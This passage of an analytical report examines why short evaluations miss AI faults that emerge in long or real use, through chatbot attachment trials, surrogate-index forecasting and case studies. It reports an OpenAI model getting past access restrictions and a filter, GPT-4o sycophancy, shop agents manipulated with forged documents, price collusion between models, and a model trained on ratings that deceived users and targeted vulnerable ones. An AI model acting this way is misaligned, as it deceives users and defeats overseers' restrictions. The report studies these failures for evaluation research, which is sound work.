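The closest thing to a test is a second trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and were surveyed again about a month later. By then, the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI company (1.3 points out of 100), compared with an effect of 5.8 points after four weeks of daily chats. Belief that AI systems are really conscious was 4.9 points higher with the warm versions after the daily chats, but only 0.9 points higher after a single session, too small a difference to rule out chance.

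The researchers also offered people the chance to stay a little longer and say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did so. The researchers describe this as twice as likely as after a single session, but only the odds doubled. This implies that about 28% did so after a single session, so the share rose by a factor of about 1.6.

These results show that one session can't replace a month of sessions. They don't test reciprocity, the assumption that the same total minutes have the same effect however they are spread out, because the people with daily chats talked for 100 to 200 minutes in total, several times as long as the others. The difference could come from the extra minutes or from spreading them over weeks. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

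A proper test would hold total chat time fixed. One group might talk to the chatbot for 150 minutes in one day, a second over a week, and a third over four weeks. The researchers would question all three groups four weeks after they started. If reciprocity held, the groups would give much the same answers. A fourth group with 600 minutes over four weeks would show how much total time matters.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

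*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. Effects in these trials are often around 0.2, which requires about 390 people per group. But two schedules that both cause some attachment may differ by only half that, 0.1, and detecting that difference takes about 1,570 people per group. The first three groups would need about 4,700 people altogether, more than twice as many as in the four-week trial.

Some evidence suggests that the spacing of sessions matters. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) surveyed young adults about how they used chatbots and whether they felt dependent on them. How often people used a chatbot, and how much their use had grown, seemed to indicate dependence better than the length of each session. If that is right, one very long session is a poor substitute for many short ones. But the survey can't show whether frequent use caused the dependence or the other way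 round. Scores on existing AI dependence questionnaires also often didn't match people's own view of whether they were dependent, so the findings may change with the questionnaire.

Heavy use and harm can also occur together for other reasons. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or talked, whether the voice was neutral or engaging, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

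People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse on these measures. The researchers set only a minimum amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The conditions that the researchers assigned at random had no significant effects. An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, reported some differences between the voice and topic conditions, which the revised version does not support.

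Voice and topic may still make a difference, even though their effects weren't significant. The 981 people were divided among three ways of talking, so each group had about 327. By the formula above, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, so it could easily miss one as small as the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

### Effects that appear after the trial

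Some changes take time to appear even after people stop using an AI system. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), one group gave up AI for two weeks. They became less lonely than the comparison group, and were still less lonely in a survey two weeks after the experiment ended. Changes in psychological needs showed up only in that survey, so a study that ended on day 14 would have missed them. A stricter two weeks wouldn't have helped, since the participants had already been asked to stop using AI altogether.

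The follow-up also shows a weakness of questionnaires. Even two weeks later, people who had given up AI reported using it much less than the comparison group did. Usage records also showed reductions, but these were not statistically significant. People may have changed their opinion of their AI use more than their actual use.

Researchers can learn more from a follow-up if the comparison group has also taken up something new. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks after that period ended, the researchers checked how much each group still did its activity. If many people kept talking to Replika but few kept playing, that would suggest the Replika users continued for a reason more specific than the habit of doing a daily task.

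Researchers can hardly control what people do over a year. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) is a follow-up to a five-week trial in which some participants used AI for social and emotional purposes. These participants reported more attachment to the AI, but dependency didn't measurably increase among them or the other participants. About a year later, the researchers surveyed the same people to see whether their previously recorded reasons for using AI predicted problematic use, such as use they couldn't control.

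This design can identify people at risk, but it can't show what a year of using a particular chatbot does to someone, because participants used whatever they liked during that year. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that effect.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. People who used it more for companionship over the year tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use the service, so the cause could run the other way, since someone who loses touch with their friends may well turn to a chatbot.

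Only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. For example, if 10% of those who answered had serious problems but 20% of the other 743 did, the true figure would be about 16%. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, but the adjustment still depends on assumptions about those who didn't.

### Paying people to stay

Attrition varies widely between trials. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) finished. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all twelve conversations.

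The last two trials paid bonuses to people who kept going. This kept the groups comparable, but it also gave people who disliked the chatbot a reason to keep talking to it. People slowly warmed to the cold versions of Llama, but in real use many of them would probably have switched to a friendlier chatbot after the first day, before they got used to the cold one. High retention therefore makes a trial better at measuring the effects of repeated use, but worse at predicting who will keep using the product.

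People in a trial also know that researchers will read their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this may change how they use a chatbot, and that trials miss people who would never agree to take part. Someone planning something they are ashamed of has good reason not to join a trial or let researchers read their conversations.

Rare harms are another problem. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, a trial with 2,000 would usually include nobody who suffers it. Even if one participant did, the researchers could not tell from that case alone whether the chatbot was responsible. They also have to stop any trial that seems to be hurting someone. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the conversation, and people used it only for technical problems.

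### What people learn from using the system

Companies can follow many more people than a trial can, because their records already contain every user's conversations. Anthropic's usage data from 2026 show that experienced users let its AI agents do more without asking permission. Some faults could plausibly take months to appear as a result. For example, an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file does little damage while its user approves every step, but much more once the user stops checking.

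A simulated user that approves everything from the start could reveal the fault in a day, but only records of real use can show how many users come to approve everything, and when.

Records of experienced users can be misleading, though. If cautious users leave sooner than trusting ones, the share of users who let an agent act freely rises even if nobody changes their behaviour. A company therefore has to follow the same people over time. The same problem affects Anthropic's figures on how success varies with length of use, since people who fail repeatedly are more likely to leave.

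*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) measured how much people's learning matters in an experiment where they tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. People using DALL-E 3 did better than those using an older, less capable generator, and also wrote longer and more careful descriptions as they went on. By replaying the descriptions, the researchers found that nearly half of the improvement came from the better descriptions and the rest from the better generator.

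This directly measures something that replay leaves out. A developer who fed DALL-E 3 the descriptions written by the earlier model's users would have seen only a little over half of the improvement that DALL-E 3's real users got.

The researchers also tried to automate the learning by having GPT-4 rewrite people's descriptions before they reached the generator. This reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%, because GPT-4 didn't know what picture the person was trying to copy. The result comes from one image task, but it is a reason for caution about using a language model to predict how users will adapt.

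People adapted during the experiment, so a developer can observe this sort of learning by giving a new model to a few hundred people for a short time. People will likely take longer to trust an agent with their files, because they usually want to see it succeed many times first.

### Forecasting from the first few weeks

The main alternative to simulation is to measure real people for a short time and forecast what happens later. Website companies have done this for years because they also need to know the long-run effects of changes they want to make now.

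Google's work on advertisements illustrates how an early gain can fade. Suppose a search engine shows 20% more advertisements. On the first day, people click on them at the usual rate, so total clicks rise by 20%. Over the following months, people learn to ignore them and click on each one 15% less often. Total clicks are then 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 times the original number, so the gain has shrunk from 20% to 2%.

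In 2015, Google researchers published a way to measure this learning. For some weeks, they showed one group of users more advertisements while another group saw the normal number. They then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned.

Researchers could do the same with chatbots by giving one group a warm chatbot and another a cold one for a month, then giving both groups the same chatbot and comparing how they talk to it. If the first group confides more in the new chatbot, the month of use has changed how people behave. This would separate human adaptation from the model's behaviour more cleanly than a questionnaire does, but it would still take a month.

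To avoid the wait, researchers need a link between early and late measurements. Susan Athey and other economists developed a method for this that they call the surrogate index. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Researchers collect records of people whom they have already followed for a long time. They estimate how the early measurement *S* predicts the late outcome *Y*, for example with a straight line, *Y* = *a* + *bS*.
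2. They run a short experiment with the new product and measure how much it changes *S*. They call this change Δ*S*.
3. They forecast that the product will change the late outcome by *b* × Δ*S*.

Suppose that among past users, each extra point of reliance on a chatbot in the first week went with 0.5 more points of dependence after six months. If a new chatbot raises first-week reliance by 4 points, the forecast is 2 more points of dependence after six months. The method is called an "index" because it combines several early measurements, such as reliance, time spent and sadness at parting, into one prediction.

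The method assumes that the early measurements carry the whole of the long-run effect. If the product also affects people in some other way, which adds *c* to the late outcome, the true effect is

*b* × Δ*S* + *c*

and the forecast leaves out *c*. For example, the chatbot might start sending messages such as "I missed you today" in its second month. If these add 3 points of dependence, the true effect is 5 points instead of 2, and no measurement from the first week would reveal it.

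The estimate of the link *b* can also be wrong. Lonely people may rely on a chatbot more in the first week and also be more likely to become dependent later, whatever the chatbot does. If loneliness explains half of the link, raising reliance by 4 points will add only 1 point of dependence, not 2. *b* may also differ between products. A student who relies on a chatbot for homework may stop when the course ends, while someone who relies on it for company may not.

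The trials give reason to choose early measurements carefully. Measuring only how engaging people found the chatbot in the first session would have captured a feeling that soon faded. A survey a month after a single session would have found that the warm versions had no effect on people's wish for AI company, but they did have an effect on daily users.

Netflix tested the surrogate index on about 200 of its past experiments. Its researchers compared forecasts from the first two weeks of data with the effects measured after nine weeks. The two usually led to the same conclusion, but the forecasts missed some changes that turned out to be successful.

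This is good evidence for the method, but in a fairly easy case. Netflix was predicting people's later viewing from their earlier viewing, which is much more direct than predicting dependence from a questionnaire. Many changes to a website have little effect, so two methods can often agree just because both find no effect. Netflix also had 200 finished experiments to learn from. Only a handful of trials have followed chatbot users for even a month, and they used different questions and models, so there is no comparable set of results for estimating *b* or checking a forecast.

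Mitchell and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn more from ordinary conversations by estimating people's psychological state from what they write. This would provide early measurements for far more people than will ever fill in a questionnaire. They caution that the estimates are rough and that people who don't mention a problem may still have it.

Developers may be able to use existing trials to predict attachment more quickly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the warmth of 100 models on the same scale as their versions of Llama. A developer could rate an unreleased model the same way within hours, then use the trial's curve to estimate the likely attachment after four weeks. If the model scored λ = 0.5 and its predecessor scored 0, the developer would have reason to expect more attachment.

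This also assumes that the early measurement, which now describes the model, accounts for the whole effect. A voice, a reminder or a more convincing memory could increase attachment without changing the rating. Memory made little difference in the four-week trial, which is slightly reassuring, but the chatbot in that trial remembered at most a month of short conversations.

The age of the models studied limits how well researchers can link early results to later ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months after OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to the GPT-5 series. To estimate how reliance in the first week predicts dependence after a year, researchers need people who began using a chatbot at least a year ago, and most of those people will have started with a model the product no longer offers.

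## Cases in which real use showed what testing had missed, and the reverse

Trials that follow people take months, so developers often discover faults only by observing real use. That happened in four of the five cases here. In the fifth, researchers saw the fault in a simulation about five months before something partly similar happened in a product.

### A model that kept trying

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company gave employees limited, monitored access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour during this internal use that existing pre-release evaluations had not revealed.

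When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one run, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to publish theirs. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and published its results. In another run, it got around a filter that had blocked it and openly told the user what it was doing. OpenAI paused access to the model.

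OpenAI does not report how long employees had been using the model by then, but the model needed only about an hour to find the weakness that let it publish its results. The behavior took a long run to appear, so a safety test that stopped after half an hour would have ended before the model got past any restrictions.

The publishing incident also happened during an evaluation of how well the model could do research, so this fault could appear without real customers or months of use. Finding it took a long enough task in a realistic setting, and someone checking what the model did as well as how it scored.

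OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training for this helped the model stay within its limits for longer. A tester can check for this fault directly with two runs that each take hours. In the first, the model gets a rule at the first step, works for 500 steps, and then gets a chance to break the rule. In the second, it gets the same rule at step 490. If it breaks the rule more often in the first run, the distance from the instruction is probably the cause.

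OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, but gives no figures. It also added a monitor that reviews whole runs and can pause them, so it is hard to know how much the tests contributed.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But the model does not misbehave in every replay, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect, so a single replay without misbehavior is weak evidence that the safeguards work. If the model repeats an action in 30% of replays, a tester needs about ten replays of each situation for a 97% chance of seeing it again.

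The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details, but objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. He also sees no explanation of how the safeguards would catch behaviour nobody anticipated. The second objection applies to any test built from past incidents, which can show whether an old fault has returned but can't check for an unfamiliar one until it has turned up somewhere else.

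### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, which compared ratings and usage between people who had the new version and people who didn't. Some of the employees who test each new model by chatting with it thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery.

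OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It had to weigh a few people's unease about the update against good test results, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. By Wednesday, several journalists who wanted to cover the story had contacted Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models.

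None of the three delays explains why the tests missed the flattery. It took only three days to notice, it was common, and it did not need a long conversation to appear. Someone who graded a few hundred replies for flattery would probably have seen it. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with, so a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

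In a shorter account published on 29 April and quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that a longer test might have caught the problem as users tired of the flattery, but the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. People with a sycophantic chatbot felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks went on. A longer test would probably have needed a different question, such as how satisfied people were with their friends.

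The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also tested the combined model, but its tests could not detect the sycophancy.

OpenAI also noticed a slower change in how people used ChatGPT. They were asking for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous to someone who wants to stop taking a medicine than to someone who wants an opinion on a slogan. So distribution shift, here a change in what people ask, can make flattery more harmful even if the model flatters people no more often than before.

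Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch. It did not report whether the new tests would have flagged the withdrawn update. Checking this would be easy and useful, because companies rarely have a model they know to be faulty. A new test that gives the withdrawn version and its predecessor similar scores is not good enough.

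### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

ChatGPT's safety tests in early 2025 mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. They also included questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively, and separate filters blocked replies that broke the rules.

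In August 2025, after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI said that the chatbot's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It also found that its filters sometimes let harmful replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was. In another post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

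About two and a half years passed between the first safeguards and the August statement, though OpenAI says only that it learned of the weakness "over time" and may have known for much of that period. The length of the conversations was one source of delay, but it is a poor explanation for a delay of years, since simulating a 300-message conversation takes hours. The more likely explanation is that the tests were mostly short.

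Later releases went through much more testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. An OpenAI addendum to the GPT-5 system card uses new sets of test conversations to compare the default model of 15 August with the one launched on 3 October. According to The Decoder, a news site, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependency.

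The figure most relevant to the August statement is the updated model's reliability of over 95% in longer and more challenging conversations. Its meaning depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations go well, about 1 in 20 still contains a failure. If 95% of replies are good and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has only about an 8% chance of containing no failure. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so the figure can't be used to predict how often the model fails in ordinary use.

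OpenAI has since described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. Like outside researchers, the company now uses synthetic conversations to look for the fault that real use revealed. It has also tested the short safety notes that ChatGPT carries from one chat to the next. With the notes, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI found that people noticed no difference in ordinary chats.

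In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters more than it would for a single reply, because ChatGPT can carry a mistaken note into later conversations. This could cause failures that surface slowly, which testers could look for by simulating a series of chats in which an early note is wrong.

### A simulated shop and a real one

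*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI testing company Andon Labs, describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, and send another agent to fill the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually takes 5 to 10 hours. The longest run reached 222 simulated days, so simulated time passed at least 500 times faster than real time.

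Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for one person who did the task for five hours. But every model had runs that failed. Typically, the agent tried to stock the vending machine before an order had arrived, then treated the delay as a disaster instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

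These breakdowns did not simply come from the model running out of memory. The day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff ordered from it and argued with it on Slack, a workplace chat service.

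Some of Claudius's failures resembled the simulated ones. *Vending-Bench* had shown in February 2025 that an agent could misread its situation and then escalate. In March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next day it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent several emails to the company's security staff. Anthropic could not determine what triggered this.

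The simulation had not shown how easily customers could take advantage of the agent. Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

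The simulated customers could not have done this because an equation determined their purchases. For each product, GPT-4o had supplied a normal price, a normal level of sales and a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. If that measure is −1.5, for example, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weather and the day of the week, but no customer can ask for a discount, so running it for longer would have shown nothing about bargaining.

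Using a language model to simulate the customer would help, but real customers also learn from one another. Suppose 70 people each try one trick a day, with a 1% chance that it works. On any given day, there is about a 50% chance that someone succeeds. If they share a chat channel, all 70 can use the trick the next day. The usual formula for volume assumes that conversations don't affect one another, so it would badly underestimate the losses.

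The Wall Street Journal had a similar experience when it ran a version of the shop for three weeks from mid-November 2025. According to Joanna Stern's article, republished by To Vima, the agent kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One used more than 140 messages to persuade it to give away goods for a day, and another persuaded it to stop charging by citing an invented company rule. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and was over $1,000 in debt.

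*Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Anthropic improved Claudius with newer models, better tools, fixed procedures for quoting prices, and a second agent acting as chief executive. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

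The journalists got this version after a week. It resisted for a while, until a reporter produced forged company documents and board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought a full context window might explain the agent's failure. *Vending-Bench* gives some reason to doubt this, though its agent had a different, much smaller memory.

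At Anthropic's offices, staff grew tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks. One proposed fixing the price of onions for January, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958, and the agents agreed until someone else told them about the ban. Such adaptation by users distorts the measurements, because the agent looks better at refusing discounts when fewer people ask for them. A tester could separate this effect from real improvement by replaying the old requests with the new agent.

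*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs now runs shops and cafés with agents, and that Petersson doubts people could do much better at running the vending machine. Petersson's company sells the idea, so this is not independent evidence. When around 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trick another Andon Labs agent, it refused requests for illegal goods and rejected a forged letter. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. Agents in *Vending-Bench* had made a similar mistake about their deliveries more than a year earlier.

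Andon Labs has used what it learned to make the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a full simulated year with adversarial suppliers. This tests for some dishonesty, but not for customers who share information with each other. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews several newer business simulations, observes that they judge an agent mainly by how much money it ends up with. A shop can make a good profit over a year even if it gave one persistent customer everything for free, so testers also have to look at individual transactions.

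Simulation has also revealed problems that a single real shop could not. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. In a real market, such an agreement could be illegal, and customers would be unlikely to notice it.

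### Manipulation that appeared in simulation first

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied where this might lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models in place of users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They repeatedly had the simulated users rate its replies, then trained it on those ratings. Conversations had only one or two exchanges.

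Within a few cycles, the chatbot was encouraging drug use when a simulated user wanted to hear that, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. It also learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. With real users, this failure would surface slowly. A customer might give a thumbs-up and find out at the airport three weeks later, by which time the rating may already have gone into training.

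In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then changed the users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Those tests would have missed the problem however large they were, because they included no such users. A random sample of the right conversations would have worked much better. If the chatbot behaved badly in half of its conversations with the 2%, the overall rate would be 1 in 100, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case.

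Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, made little difference. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then began to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to spot.

The simulation appeared in November 2024, about five months before the GPT-4o update, and anticipated only part of the problem. In both cases, training on users' ratings seems to have made the model too eager to please, and the tests in use did not show it. But OpenAI describes general flattery, with several causes, and gives no evidence that GPT-4o singled out susceptible people, as the simulated model did. GPT-4o's failure to recognise delusion and dependency is nearly the opposite, since a model has to recognise vulnerable users to target them. The general tendency to agree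 with users was already known, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues cite research on it from 2022.

The simulation came before comparable trouble in a product, if sycophancy made worse by users' ratings counts as comparable. The more alarming result, targeting, remains a warning. The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers set them up to, which the researchers defend by arguing that a small minority of real users plausibly would too. This shows that targeting could happen, but not how often. The simulation's main advantage was speed, because with real users each cycle would have required releasing a model, collecting ratings and training again, and would have exposed people to harm.

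### Faults that never become public

Readers can learn very little about how well simulation works from four cases in which tests missed something and one in which a simulation came first. When a test catches a fault before release, the developer usually fixes it and has no reason to announce it. OpenAI's report that replay could have caught calculator hacking is an exception, but its researchers already knew about that fault.

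Suppose a company's tests catch 90 of 100 faults, and the public hears about 5 of the 10 they missed but only 1 of the 90 they caught. Someone counting the publicised cases might conclude that the tests catch 1 in 6 faults, or 17%, instead of 90%. Faults that go unnoticed in real use can have the opposite effect, making the tests look better than they are.

The cases are also unusual because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the accounts and chose what to include. Project Vend invited people to misbehave, so customers found its weaknesses faster than an ordinary shop's customers would.

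A developer could use its own records to estimate how many faults both methods missed. Suppose simulation finds 40 faults in a new model and a limited release finds 30, with 20 on both lists. Simulation found two thirds of the faults found in the release. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 60 in total. The developer knows of 50, so about 10 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The calculation assumes that being easy to find one way doesn't make a fault easier to find the other way. That is unlikely, since common faults turn up in both, so the true number of missing faults is probably higher than 10. Faults that take six months to develop would also be on neither list.

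| Case | Tests beforehand | What real use showed | Time until it showed | Simulated later? | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Evaluations suited to shorter tasks | The model got round restrictions and forgot instructions | About an hour within one run; total period of use not published | Yes, in tests built from the incidents and in imperfect replays | Length |
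| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Offline tests, a small A/B test and expert testers | Flattery and encouragement of anger and impulsive plans | About three days | OpenAI promised sycophancy tests but did not report trying them on the withdrawn version | None of the three; no test measured sycophancy |
| ChatGPT's safeguards, 2025 | Mostly tests of direct harm by malicious users | Safeguards weakened in long conversations | Up to two and a half years | Yes, in simulated long conversations | Length, within and across chats |
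| Project Vend, 2025–26 | *Vending-Bench*, with an equation as the customers | Customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods | Days in the newsroom | Partly; *Vending-Bench 2* adds adversarial suppliers | Volume, and customers learning new tricks |
| Training on users' ratings, 2024–25 | Simulated users; standard tests missed the harm | General flattery in GPT-4o, but no evidence of targeting | About five months after the simulation | The simulation came first | Elapsed time, for repeated rounds of release and training |
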